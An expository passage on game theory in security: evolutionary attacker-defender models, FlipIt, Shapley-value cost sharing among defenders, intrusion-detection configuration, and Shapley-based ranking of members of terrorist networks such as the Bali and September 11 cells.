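Bashir and colleagues assume that an undefended target is worth attacking (c_a < b_a) and that the benefit of defending exceeds its cost (c_d < b_d ≤ w). They drew 100,000 random games within these limits and tested every rest point. Exactly one point was stable in 98.4% of the games, and two were stable in the other 1.6%. The most common stable state, in 39.8% of games, had all defenders defending and all attackers attacking. Defence without attack was the next most common, followed by attack without defence. The state with neither defence nor attack was never stable.

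One of the printed conditions has a sign error. For "defend, no attack" the paper asks that c_a exceed b_a(1 + v). Its own list of eigenvalues gives b_a − c_a − b_av for the attacker at this point, which is negative when

c_a > b_a(1 − v).

The correct condition is that an attack on a defended target costs more than it brings in on average. The printed condition can never hold, because c_a is always below b_a. Since the sampled games often reached this state, the computations must have used the correct formula.

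With the corrected condition, evolutionary stability depends on whether attacking is worthwhile against a defended target and whether defending is worthwhile when an attack is certain. The latter requires c_d < v(b_d + w).

| | Defending pays under attack | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking pays against defence** | defend, attack | no defence, attack |
| **It does not** | defend, no attack | defend, no attack *or* no defence, attack |

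Attacking an undefended target is always profitable, and in the top row attacking a defended one is too, so attacking is dominant. Once "no attack" is eliminated, a single comparison determines the defender's choice. In the lower left cell, defending is dominant because it is worthwhile with or without an attack, and once "no defence" is eliminated, the attacker does best not to attack. Iterated elimination therefore solves every game with a single stable point, without differential equations. The lower right cell holds the games with two stable points, where elimination removes nothing. This cell is small because it requires a defence that works less than half the time, an attack that costs more than half its prize, and a cost of defence in the narrow range between v(b_d + w) and b_d.

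Take w = 1, b_d = 0.8, c_d = 0.3, b_a = 0.8 and c_a = 0.2. If the defence stops half of all attacks, attacking a defended target still earns 0.2, and the stable state is "defend, attack". The defender gets −0.4 in that state, compared with 0.5 if there were no attacks. If the defence stops 80% of attacks, attacking earns −0.04 and the stable state is "defend, no attack".

Cycles are missing because the model gives b_d, the benefit of not being breached, only to firms that defend. A cycle needs defenders who stop defending when attacks stop, but here defending has a payoff 0.5 higher than not defending even if nobody attacks. A firm that nobody attacks is not breached either. If that firm also receives its 0.8, the top left cell of the payoff table changes from 0 to 0.8, and with an 80% defence no stable state is left. Defending is then better only when enough attackers are active, and attacking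 is better only when enough defenders have stopped defending. The populations circle a point at which 94% defend and 21% attack, much as in the alarm game. The same change would turn the whole lower left cell, which holds nearly all the "defend, no attack" games, into cycles. The result about which outcomes are stable is therefore much weaker than it appears from the 100,000 games, because it depends on one entry in the payoff table.

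Bashir and colleagues found no stable interior point in the games they considered, but they left open whether one exists in some other game. They turned to numerical work and gave an example with eigenvalues 0.0415 and −0.0415. These are equal and opposite, so the point is a saddle, and the general argument shows that no choice of payoffs would make an interior point stable.

The 39.8% also depends on the range of payoffs sampled, because it measures how much of that range leads to "defend, attack". The paper lists no upper limit on the attacker's prize, for example, and sampling larger prizes would have produced more games in which attacking is worthwhile despite a defence. The paper also compares its results with data on attacks reported between 2014 and 2020, in which small organisations and those with weak prevention suffered more, but any model in which defences stop attacks would fit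 that pattern.

The paper also finds that "defend, no attack" is most common when v is about 0.9 and less common near 1. It attributes this drop to the high cost of a perfect defence, but in the model the cost of defence does not depend on v. At v = 1 an attack on a defended target never succeeds, and "defend, no attack" is the only stable state in every game. The drop probably comes from how the games were grouped by v.

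When Bashir and colleagues set the attacker's expected fine at 0.1, whether or not the attack succeeds, "defend, no attack" became the most common state, and it stayed so at 0.5. An equal fine in both cases has the same effect as a higher cost of attack, so the elimination argument still applies. The paper concludes that even a small chance of enforcement matters. But an expected fine of 0.1 per attempt is a tenth of the value of the most valuable asset, so if the police catch one attacker in a hundred, the penalty has to be ten times that asset's value.

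In games that elimination can solve, imitation leads to the same answer, as it does in a single population. In the 1.6% of games with two stable points, the starting shares determine which one is reached. The replicator equation also gives the speed. In the example with an 80% defence, the payoff from attacking is only 0.04 lower than from staying away, so once nearly everyone defends, the share of attackers halves about every 17 units of time. With a 95% defence, the difference is 0.16 and the share halves about every 4 units. A defence just above the threshold would eventually end the attacks, but its owner might well abandon it before then.

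### Agents that both attack and defend

In a follow-up, *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) let each agent choose both whether to attack others and whether to defend itself, which gives four strategies. When two agents meet, they take turns as attacker and defender, and each earns the average of its payoffs in the two roles. The paper gives as examples national cyber agencies, which both attack and defend, and companies whose "red teams" test their own defences. The agencies fit the model better, since a red team attacks with permission and does its target no harm.

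The payoffs are those of the earlier model, with p_d in place of v. Attacking a defended agent stops paying when

p_d > 1 − c_a/b_a,

which is the corrected condition from the 2025 paper, rearranged. If an attack costs 0.2 and a success brings 1, the defence has to stop more than 80% of attacks. The threshold says nothing about undefended agents, which remain worth attacking however good other agents' defences are.

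Putting both roles in one population doesn't change which states are evolutionarily stable. Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, classified all games with two roles and two actions per role. Leaving ties aside, such a game has one ESS, two opposite ones, or none when the best replies form a cycle. In the cyclic case, copying an attacking action and a defending action together affects the dynamics. Depending on how these actions are combined across the population, the strategies' shares either spiral in towards a mixture or spiral out until chance eliminates some strategies.

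The 2026 paper mainly compares agents who meet at random with agents on a square grid who meet only their four neighbours. Under random mixing, attacking and defensive strategies coexisted over a broad range of costs and defence strengths, with gradual transitions between them. On the grid, the transitions were sharp, and "defend, don't attack" prevailed across a much wider range of conditions. Bashir and colleagues attribute this to network reciprocity, in which peaceful agents form clusters, benefit from each other, and are copied by agents at the clusters' edges.

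That could well happen, because an agent who refrains from attacking spares its neighbours a loss. But the two settings also differed in other ways:

- The mixed population had 100 agents and ran for 30,000 updates, about 300 for each agent. The grid had 10,000 agents and ran for about 30,000 updates each.
- Agents on the grid compared payoffs added up over four neighbours, while mixed agents compared averages, so the same advantage counted for up to four times as much on the grid.
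- Copying was close to random. With the selection strength the paper used, an agent comparing two strategies whose payoffs differ by 0.2 prefers the better one 50.5% of the time. Luck can easily outweigh so slight a bias among 100 agents, but not among 10,000.

A small population and weak selection would be expected to blur the borders with or without a grid. Running a mixed population of 10,000 agents for as long, with payoffs on the same scale, would separate the grid's effect from theirs.

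The grid results also closely match the simple threshold. In one set of runs, with b_a = 0.7 and p_d = 0.5, the threshold gives a critical attack cost of 0.35. Attackers persisted at a cost of 0.2 and declined at 0.4 and 0.7.

Some of the random-mixing results are harder to trust. In one setting, the paper reports that the population ends up neither attacking nor defending. But with the stated payoffs, defending brings a benefit of 1.2 at a cost of 0.2 even when nobody attacks, so every agent should defend. The payoff table also omits a player's own decision to defend, which the formula above it includes. The threshold depends on neither that reported outcome nor the table, so it is the safer result to use.

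### FlipIt and cloud storage

In 2017, Ahmed Abass and co-authors applied evolutionary game theory to cloud storage attacks in which intruders return repeatedly to steal data unnoticed. FlipIt, a game in which two players secretly retake a resource, with a payoff penalty for each move, suits this kind of contest. A small version shows when the game has an ESS.

Suppose storage providers check and clean their systems every 2.5 or every 4 units of time, at a cost of 1 per check. Intruders either strike every 4 units, at a cost of 1.5 per strike, or stay out. Both sides start their schedules at random times, so after a strike the intruder holds the system for half a checking interval on average.

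| | Strike every 4 | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **Check every 2.5** | 0.2875, −0.0625 | 0.6, 0 |
| **Check every 4** | 0.25, 0.125 | 0.75, 0 |

Frequent checks make striking unprofitable, so intruders leave. Providers then save money by checking less often, and the intruders come back. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, so the game has no ESS. Because striking pays less as more providers check often, and frequent checking pays more as more intruders strike, the populations circle a point where two-thirds of providers check often and four-fifths of intruders strike.

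Whether the populations cycle depends on the cost of a strike. A strike gains 1.25 units of control against frequent checks and 2 against infrequent ones. If it costs less than 1.25, striking is dominant, providers do best to check often, and that pair of strategies is an ESS. If it costs more than 2, staying out is dominant and providers can check every 4 units. The populations cycle only when the cost is between these two values. Raising the intruders' cost from 1.5 to 1.9 would therefore leave the cycle in place, but a provider that could raise it to just above 2, for example by making stolen credentials expire, would end the strikes and could also check less often.

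### Spotting a misused ESS

Security papers often call a result an ESS when it is something weaker or different. A reader can usually tell this from the payoffs and equations.

- If the claimed ESS has attackers attacking, or defenders defending, with a probability between 0 and 1, look at whether players in the same role affect each other's payoffs. If they don't, Selten's theorem rules it out, and the most the paper has found is a mixed Nash equilibrium.
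- If a paper with two populations and two actions each reports that simulations settled at an interior point, add the two diagonal entries of the Jacobian there. Under the replicator equation they sum to zero, so the settling came from the numerical method or from some other learning rule.
- A corner with an eigenvalue of exactly zero has a tie. It may be a Nash equilibrium, but between separate populations it isn't an ESS.
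- In a single population with three or more actions, simulations that converge are not enough, and the paper also has to check Maynard Smith's conditions. Cressman and Apaloo note that asymptotic stability and evolutionary stability coincide when players interact only across roles.
- One firm facing one intruder is not a population. If neither copies anyone, the paper has found an equilibrium of an ordinary game, and the word "evolutionary" adds nothing.

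## Computing the Shapley value and sharing the cost of defence

Evolutionary models describe attackers and defenders who act without coordination. Defenders who face a common threat can also sign an agreement to buy protection together, and the Shapley value is one rule for sharing the cost. Calculating it requires knowing what every possible group of defenders could achieve, or would have to pay, without the others.

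### The formula and a shared perimeter

The list is called the characteristic function. It gives a number v(S) to every group S of the n players, with 0 for the empty group. When the numbers are costs, the usual notation is c(S). A player i who joins S makes a marginal contribution of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and the Shapley value averages these contributions over all n! orders in which the players could join:

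φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S without player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

Suppose three neighbouring sites need perimeter protection that would cost them 10, 20 and 30 separately. A shared perimeter costs a group only the highest of its members' separate costs, so all three together pay 30 instead of 60. Each row below shows what the sites pay if they join in a given order and each covers the cost it adds.

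| Order of joining | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **Average** | **3.33** | **8.33** | **18.33** |

A quicker way is to split each 10 of cost equally among the sites that need it. All three sites split the first 10, sites 2 and 3 split the next 10, and site 3 pays the last 10 alone.

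Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group achieves or pays.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: a player's share of two games combined is the sum of their shares in each.

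The quick calculation uses all four axioms. Additivity lets the sites treat each layer of cost as a separate game, the null-player condition means site 1 pays nothing towards the second layer, and symmetry and efficiency split each layer equally among the sites that need it. Every characteristic function is a sum of layers like these, some of them negative, so only one rule satisfies all four axioms.

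### Would anyone leave?

A division of costs is in the core if no group S pays more than c(S), so that no group could do better by leaving together. Sites 2 and 3 together pay 26.67, while a perimeter for just those two would cost 30. Sites 1 and 3 pay 21.67 instead of 30, sites 1 and 2 pay 11.67 instead of 20, and each site pays less than it would alone. The Shapley shares are therefore in the core.

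Many other divisions are also stable. Each site could pay 10, or site 3 could pay the whole 30, and no group would gain by leaving. The core rules out unstable divisions but does not determine which stable one to use. If site 1 needed protection costing only 6, it would do better to leave than pay an equal share of 10, while its Shapley share would be 2.

The Shapley shares are in the core here because a site adds less cost to a larger group than to a smaller one, a property called submodularity. If only the sites in a given group had arrived, in the same order as in any row of the table, their bills would have added up to the group's own cost. The presence of other sites can only lower those bills, so no group pays more than its own cost in any row. Every row is therefore in the core, and so is the average of the rows.

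### Credit for three sensors

The same arithmetic can divide credit among sensors. Suppose three routes lead into a compound, and watching them is worth 60, 30 and 30. Sensor A covers the first and second routes, B the second and third, and C only the third. Sensors that cover the same route share its value equally, so A gets 60 + 15 = 75, B gets 15 + 15 = 30, and C gets 15.

| Sensor | Value covered alone | Loss if removed | Shapley value |
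|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 15 |

Removing B loses nothing, because A and C cover all three routes without it. B still earns a quarter of the credit, since in many orders it is added before the sensors that duplicate it. Removing C alone would also lose nothing, but removing both B and C would lose 30. A manager who wants to cut costs therefore needs the loss column, recalculated after each cut, rather than the Shapley values. The loss column assumes perfect sensors. If each sensor failed independently one day in ten, removing B would lose 5.4 on average.

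The core of this game is empty. B could cover 60 alone, so its owner would want at least 60. But A and C could cover 120 without B, so their owners would want the entire 120. No division can satisfy both demands. (The demands make sense only if each group could sell its coverage separately, for example to a rival customer. If all three sensors belong to one company, nobody can leave and the empty core does not matter.)

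As with the perimeter, each newcomer adds less to a larger group. This is good for sharing costs, because one more member adds little to a large group's costs, but bad for sharing gains, because one more member also adds little to its gains. A single Shapley value therefore measures a member's fair credit, but not whether the member is indispensable or willing to join.

### What a group can achieve when an attacker responds

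The perimeter costs and the routes were fixed, but real attackers change their plans when the defence changes. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) notes that Shapley's first assumption was that a player's value depends only on the characteristic function, not on the situation that produced it. Everything about the attacker must therefore be represented in v(S), which can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

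Suppose one guard can protect site X and another can protect site Y, and a guard stops any attack. If an attack succeeds, the defenders lose 10 at X or 6 at Y, and the attacker gains 2 at X or 5 at Y.

| Guards present | Loss in the worst case | Loss if the attacker picks the more rewarding target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| X's guard | 6 | 6 |
| Y's guard | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Let v(S) be the loss that a group S of guards prevents. In the worst case, X's guard prevents 4 alone, Y's guard prevents nothing alone, and the two together prevent 10, so their Shapley values are 7 and 3. If the attacker instead follows its own interests, the equilibrium payoffs give Shapley values of 5 and 1. Y's guard alone now increases the loss, because it diverts the attack from Y to X.

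If an attack on X caused a loss of 13, the equilibrium values would be 6.5 for X's guard and −0.5 for Y's guard. *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (2026) describes players with negative values as either treated unfairly or a net burden on the group. Because the shares must add up to the group's total, the other players together receive more than that total. Charging Y's guard would be a mistake here, because no attack succeeds when both guards are present, and the loss is 6 without Y's guard.

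The same question arises for defenders outside the group. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined v(S) as what S can guarantee itself even if everyone else tries to harm it. Gromova, Marova and Gromov (2019), in *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games*, compare this definition with several alternatives. Under the worst-case definition, two separate groups never lose by merging, but critics object that outsiders rarely aim only to do harm. Xiang, Luo and Yang (2025), in *The Allocation of Interests and The Maximization of Each Player's Benefits*, add that in a two-player game the worst-case figure is never higher than the player's Nash payoff and is often lower. It can therefore understate what a player gets without cooperation.

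Equilibrium definitions of v(S) are more realistic, but a game can have several equilibria, and then v(S) has no single value. They also take more computation, and one of them requires solving 2ⁿ − n equilibrium problems, which is 1,014 for ten firms. Gromova and colleagues therefore propose a definition that needs less computation, in which insiders and outsiders all use strategies that the analyst has already computed.

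This choice greatly affects what one firm would pay outside the coalition in the example of ten firms sharing a network, from the discussion of voluntary participation. If all ten cooperate, each pays 0.330.

| What the other nine do | Cost to the firm that leaves |
|---|---|
| Try to harm it, by making no effort | 1 |
| Each look after themselves | 1 |
| Stay together and do what is best for the nine | 0.111 |

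The Shapley share is 0.330 in every case, because the firms are identical and the shares must add up to the total. But the firm should stay in the first two cases and leave in the third. The last two rows are both equilibria, so choosing "the equilibrium payoff" doesn't determine whether the firm should stay either.

Defenders who know nothing about an attacker's preferences can sensibly assume the worst about its behaviour. Making the same assumption about neighbouring firms is far too pessimistic, and it makes cooperation look more stable than it is.

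### Early uses in intrusion detection

Tansu Alpcan and Tamer Başar, who also devised the alarm game, brought the Shapley value into intrusion detection in 2003. They modelled a network of sensors and proposed a warning system to give administrators a simple overview of the network's security. According to *賽局理論在資訊安全上的應用* ("Applying game theory to information security"), a 2007 paper by Wu (吳), Chen (陳) and Wu (吳), the system had green, yellow and red alert levels and used Shapley values to decide which sensors deserved priority. Wu and colleagues objected that the 2003 paper did not explain what the values should mean to a manager, and that its model of attacks was unconnected to its ranking of sensors.

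One proposed model computes the Shapley value in two steps. In the first step, each detection node plays a game against an attacker, who can launch a simple attack, launch one that spreads, or do nothing. The mixed Nash equilibrium gives each node a risk value, which is the probability of an attack plus the probability of detection. In the second step, a group of nodes wins if its risk values add up to at least the threshold for the current alert level, and the Shapley value measures how much each node contributes to winning.

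Wu and colleagues tested this on 20 nodes with invented parameters. The risk values ranged from 0.252 to 50.638, and the thresholds for green, yellow, orange and red were 10.08, 20.15, 30.23 and 40.31. With a cut-off of 0.9, the method selected four nodes at green, two at yellow and one each at orange and red.

The scores cannot be Shapley values. A winning group has a value of 1, so the Shapley values of the 20 nodes should average 0.05, yet at green every node scored above 0.8. The printed formula counts every winning group that contains the node, including those that would have won without it, so it gives the chance that the group has reached the threshold by the time the node has joined. The four nodes selected at green are those whose own risk value is above 10.08. Their true Shapley values would be equal, and each less than a quarter.

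The correction would not change the ranking, because in a game of this kind a node with a higher risk value never gets a lower Shapley value. A manager could therefore get the same ranking by sorting the risk values, but those are doubtful too. In the alarm game, the odds of an attack are 1/4 and the odds of an alarm are 5, so the risk value is 5.25. Doubling the defender's loss from a missed attack would halve the attack rate and lower the risk value to 5.11, so the more valuable system would rank lower.

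Zhu and Başar (2011), in *Indices of Power in Optimal IDS Default Configuration*, applied the Shapley value to the configuration of intrusion detection systems. A system such as Snort has about fifty categories of detection rules, called libraries, and running all of them takes too much computing power. In their example, an attack has five steps. Library 1 detects two of them, libraries 2 and 3 detect one each, and nothing detects the last. A set of libraries succeeds if it detects at least three steps, so it needs library 1 and at least one of the others.

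Library 1 completes a successful set in four of the six orders, and libraries 2 and 3 do so in one order each, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. (The paper prints 1/3 for library 1, but the shares would then not add up to 1.) Libraries 1 and 2 can succeed without 3, and 1 and 3 can succeed without 2, so the core contains only the division that gives everything to library 1. The Shapley value therefore lies outside the core. *A Parametric Worst-Case Approach to Fairness in TU-Cooperative Games* (2012) cites this kind of case as a reason not to use the Shapley value everywhere.

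Software libraries cannot leave a coalition, so the core matters little for Zhu and Başar's application. A bigger problem is that they choose the set of libraries with the highest total Shapley value that fits the budget. Applied to the three sensors, this rule selects A and B, with a total of 105, over A and C, with a total of 90. Both pairs cover every route, so the rule wastes money if B costs more than C and both pairs fit the budget.

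### Firms that can contaminate one another

In 2013, testers found horse meat in products that shops and fast-food chains in Britain and Ireland had sold as beef. A supplier had mixed it in to cut costs, and Tesco was among the retailers that suffered. In *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks*, Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2022) model firms that face this kind of risk and can share the cost of removing it.

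Each firm can pay to clean up its own operations, and can pay separately to inspect what comes from each partner. It is safe only if it has cleaned up and inspects everything that comes from unsafe partners. Otherwise it faces an expected penalty. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, by contrast, airlines could not inspect transferred bags.

For example, suppose two retailers buy from one supplier. Cleaning up costs each firm 20, and inspecting the supplier's goods costs each retailer 4. The expected penalty is 30 for an unsafe retailer and 17 for an unsafe supplier. If the firms do not cooperate, each retailer pays 24 to be safe and the supplier does nothing. If the supplier cleans up as well, nobody has to inspect, and the total cost falls from 65 to 60.

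| | Alone | Shapley value | "Agreeable allocation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each retailer** | 24 | 22.5 | 24 |
| **Supplier** | 17 | 15 | 12 |
| **Total** | 65 | 60 | 60 |

With the Shapley value, each retailer pays the supplier 2.5 towards cleaning up. This division is in the core. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan prove that the Shapley value is in the core for any network of this kind if firms know only their own costs and assume that everyone outside their group is unsafe. Under these assumptions, costs are submodular, as they were for the perimeter.

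The result fails if firms can see what the others are doing. Suppose one retailer stays out of the agreement. The other retailer and the supplier will still have the supplier clean up, because together they then pay 40 instead of 41. The retailer outside sees this, stops inspecting and pays only 20. So neither retailer will agree to pay more than 20, and the supplier will not agree to pay more than 17. These limits add up to 57, which is less than the 60 they must cover, so the core is empty. *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, 2013) describes the same weakness in cooperating detection systems, where some can keep asking for help without ever giving any.

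Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan raise two further objections to the Shapley value. First, no fast algorithm can compute it exactly for every such network unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Second, what one firm pays another can depend on firms the payer doesn't deal with. If there were only one retailer in the example, it would pay the supplier 3.5. A second retailer lowers this to 2.5, although the two retailers may know nothing about each other.

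Their alternative, the agreeable allocation, builds the group in stages. It starts with the firms that would make themselves safe anyway, then adds those worth including once the earlier ones have joined. Each earlier partner pays a later one the full inspection cost that the later one saves it, and partners who join at the same stage split the saving. Each payment depends only on the two firms involved, the allocation is quick to compute, and it is in the core when firms know only their own costs. In the example, each retailer pays the supplier 4, and the supplier gets the entire gain of 5. The retailers save nothing, so they have no positive reason to sign.

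Sometimes no agreeable allocation exists. Suppose three firms all trade with one another, with the same costs as before and a penalty of 25. A firm acting alone would pay 28 to make itself safe, so no firm is willing to go first, although all three could be safe for 20 each. The Shapley value still charges each firm 20. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan prove that, when all firms have the same costs, dense clusters like this are what prevent an agreeable allocation.

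They tested the idea on 2,339 alliances formed among 3,073 firms in food manufacturing between 2006 and 2020. These formed 792 separate networks, of which 50 had at least five firms. They had no data on security costs or penalties, so they drew them at random, 1,000 times for each network. The agreeable allocation existed in 56.7% of cases. The Shapley value took a simple form, which partners could settle in pairs, in only 0.79% of cases. The agreeable allocation existed most often in a star-shaped network, at 74.3% of cases. It existed in only 2.6% and 4% of cases in two groups of six firms where each firm was allied with every other firm in its group.

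The gap between 56.7% and 0.79% comes largely from the ranges chosen for the simulation. The simple form arises when every firm would make itself safe without help. For a firm with d partners, doing so cost about 20 + 4d on average, while the penalty averaged only 20 + d, so few firms would have done it. In a second test, firms that sold to consumers had much larger penalties, and the penalty halved with each step away from the consumer. Partners could then settle the Shapley value in pairs in 34.47% of cases, and the agreeable allocation existed in 71.35%. When the same total penalty was spread evenly over all the firms, the two allocations were nearly always the same. Which rule is practical therefore depends mainly on how large penalties are compared with the cost of protection, and the alliance data don't show this.

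### Defenders who do not pay one another

The Shapley value assumes that players can pool their gains and transfer money to one another. Police forces or countries that guard overlapping sets of targets often cannot. Researchers who study security games with several defenders therefore tend to use the core, which can be defined by comparing each defender's own payoff before and after a group leaves.

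In *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) study defenders who value targets differently and face one attacker, who sees how often each target is guarded. Defenders who form a coalition pool their guards and act as one. For example, if two defenders each guard a target half the time independently, it is unguarded a quarter of the time, but in a coalition they can take turns and guard it all the time.

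The usual assumption that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers also fails when there are several defenders, because they may prefer different targets. Mutzari and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker usually, but not always, chooses a target whose reward is close to the highest available, so that small errors about its preferences have only small effects.

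Whether a group would leave depends on how it expects the others to respond, just as v(S) did. In the version called the α-core, the remaining defenders can take revenge, and leaving fails if this keeps any member of the group from gaining. Mutzari and colleagues prove that an arrangement close to this core always exists when the attacker is predictable enough and there are not so many guards that an attack is almost sure to fail. They also give a fast way to find one. In the γ-core, the others don't take revenge, and there may be no stable arrangement.

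Their example has four defenders with one guard each, and six targets. Defenders 1 and 2 each get between 0 and 1 from an attack on any of the first three targets, depending on whether the attack succeeds, and between 5 and 6 from an attack on any of the others. For defenders 3 and 4 it is the other way round. Either pair can leave and get at least 4 each by pushing attacks towards the targets where the other pair gets at most 1. But any attack gives each member of one pair at most 1 and each member of the other at most 6, so the average payoffs of one defender from each pair add up to at most 7. Stability would require at least 8, since each defender must get at least 4.

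The existence result relies on the strong assumption that defenders will take revenge, even though this may hurt them. A police force, for example, would have trouble explaining to the public why it weakened its own patrols to punish a neighbour.

### Estimating the value by sampling orders

The cost of the perimeter was easy to divide because it came in layers. Without a shortcut like this, the Shapley formula requires v(S) for every group. Twenty detection nodes form about a million groups and can join in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Each additional node doubles the number of groups.

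The usual solution is to draw random orders of the players, record what each player adds in each order, and average the results. In the perimeter example, site 1 pays 10 if it comes first, which happens a third of the time, and nothing otherwise. The typical error in the estimate of its 3.33 share is 0.47 after 100 orders and 0.047 after 10,000, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many orders.

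If a group either succeeds or fails, about 18,400 random orders are enough to estimate one player's value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether there are 20 players or 2,000. That error is too large for a player whose true value is 0.001. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of that value, or 0.0001, takes about 100,000 orders.

Sampled estimates also cover a shared cost exactly, because the bills from any single order add up to the total and so do their averages. If costs are submodular, the bills from every order are also in the core, so the estimate is in the core even after a few draws. This weakens the first objection of Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, who show that computing the cost of any one group is fast in their model. The firms could therefore quickly find a stable bill that is very close to the Shapley value. Payments that depend on distant firms remain a difficulty.

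Whoever draws the orders could also bias the result. If site 1 could secretly reject one unlucky draw each time and take another, its expected bill would fall from 3.33 to 1.11 and the other sites would make up the difference. *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (2024) designs procedures for players who might cheat in this way. It limits how much an adversary can cheat and calculates how many samples are enough to keep the shares close to the true values. A neutral auditor with a public source of random numbers would be simpler, if the defenders can agree on one.

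## Ranking the members of a hostile network by Shapley value

In the examples so far, the coalition consisted of defenders. An intelligence agency can also apply the Shapley value to its opponents, by treating the members of a terrorist network as players and calculating how much each one contributes. The agency uses the scores to set priorities rather than to divide money, because it can follow only part of a network, as Hamers, Husslage and Lindelauf (2011) explain in *Centraliteitsanalyses van terroristische netwerken* ("Centrality analyses of terrorist networks"), a report for the Dutch justice research centre.

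### From contacts to a game

An analyst draws the network with a point for each person and a line for each known contact. The connectivity game, which Amer and Giménez introduced in 2004, defines a characteristic function on this network. A group has a value of 1 if all its members can reach each other through contacts inside the group, and 0 otherwise. A person alone has a value of 0.

Suppose A knows B, and B knows C, but A and C do not know each other. The groups AB, BC and ABC have a value of 1, and AC has a value of 0.

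| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/6** | **4/6** | **1/6** |

B has two links and the others have one each, so counting links makes B twice as important as A. The Shapley value makes B four times as important, because A and C can do nothing together without B. (Some versions of the game give a person alone a value of 1. The Shapley values stay the same, since the change treats everyone alike and the total is still 1.)

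Both methods rank the chain in the same order, but their rankings differ for a slightly larger network in which members 1, 2, 3 and 4 all know one another, 4 also knows 5, and 5 knows 6. The table compares the Shapley value with the three standard measures of centrality, or a person's importance in a network. Degree counts a person's links. Closeness improves as the total number of steps to everyone else falls. Betweenness here is the number of pairs whose shortest path runs through the person.

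| Member | Links | Steps to everyone else | Pairs connected through them | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.333 |
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 0 | −0.167 |

Member 5 has fewer links than member 1 but four times the Shapley value, because nobody else can reach member 6. But betweenness also ranks members 4 and 5 highest, and it is much easier to compute. The Shapley value may have an advantage in that the analyst can include more in the characteristic function than the links between members.

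Member 6 has a negative Shapley value because 6 adds value only by joining 5 alone, and disconnects any connected group of two or more that does not include 5. For example, members 1 and 2 can talk to each other, but adding 6 disconnects the group and reduces its value to 0. This is a strange way to measure a threat, since two plotters do not become harmless when a third person they cannot reach joins them.

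### The Bali and September 11 networks

Lindelauf, Hamers and Husslage (2013), in *Cooperative game theoretic centrality analysis of terrorist networks*, applied the idea to two attacks. The first was the October 2002 bombing in Bali by Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist group in Southeast Asia. The bombing killed 202 people, according to the Counter Extremism Project. The data on the cell came from Koschade (2006), in *A Social Network Analysis of Jemaah Islamiyah*, which weighted each link by how often and how long the two people were in contact.

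Lindelauf and colleagues gave a connected group a value equal to its number of links divided by the sum of their weights. They chose this measure, which gives a high value to groups whose members rarely talk, because a cell has to avoid discovery while it prepares. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2018) estimated the values in *The Shapley Group Value* by sampling random orders of the members. Samudra, who played a key role in the bombings, came first with 0.358, followed by Muklas (0.048), Feri (0.032), Azahari (0.012) and Sarijo (0.005).

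The case for the method rests on two of these men: Azahari bin Husin, the bomb expert and supposed "brain" of the operation, and Feri, a suicide bomber. Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues point out in *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games* that standard centrality measures rank both low. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the men's roles were known before the analysis and Azahari's score is about a thirtieth of Samudra's. It is also unclear whether a suicide bomber should rank third, since the cell might have found another one more easily than another bomb-maker.

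The second case was the network of the nineteen hijackers of September 11, 2001, which Valdis Krebs had reconstructed from public sources. Lindelauf and colleagues gave each person a weight and valued a connected group at the sum of its members' weights. The personal data included attendance at training camps and signs of radicalisation, such as suicide testaments, according to *Math helps to find terrorists*, an article in Tilburg University's newspaper, Univers.

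Abdul Aziz Al-Omari ranked first because he was the only link between three other hijackers and the rest of the network. Mohamed Atta, whom most accounts describe as a ringleader, ranked sixth.

### Why the calculation is hard

Michalak and colleagues proved that computing the Shapley value of a connectivity game is #P-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and researchers generally don't expect such a method to exist.

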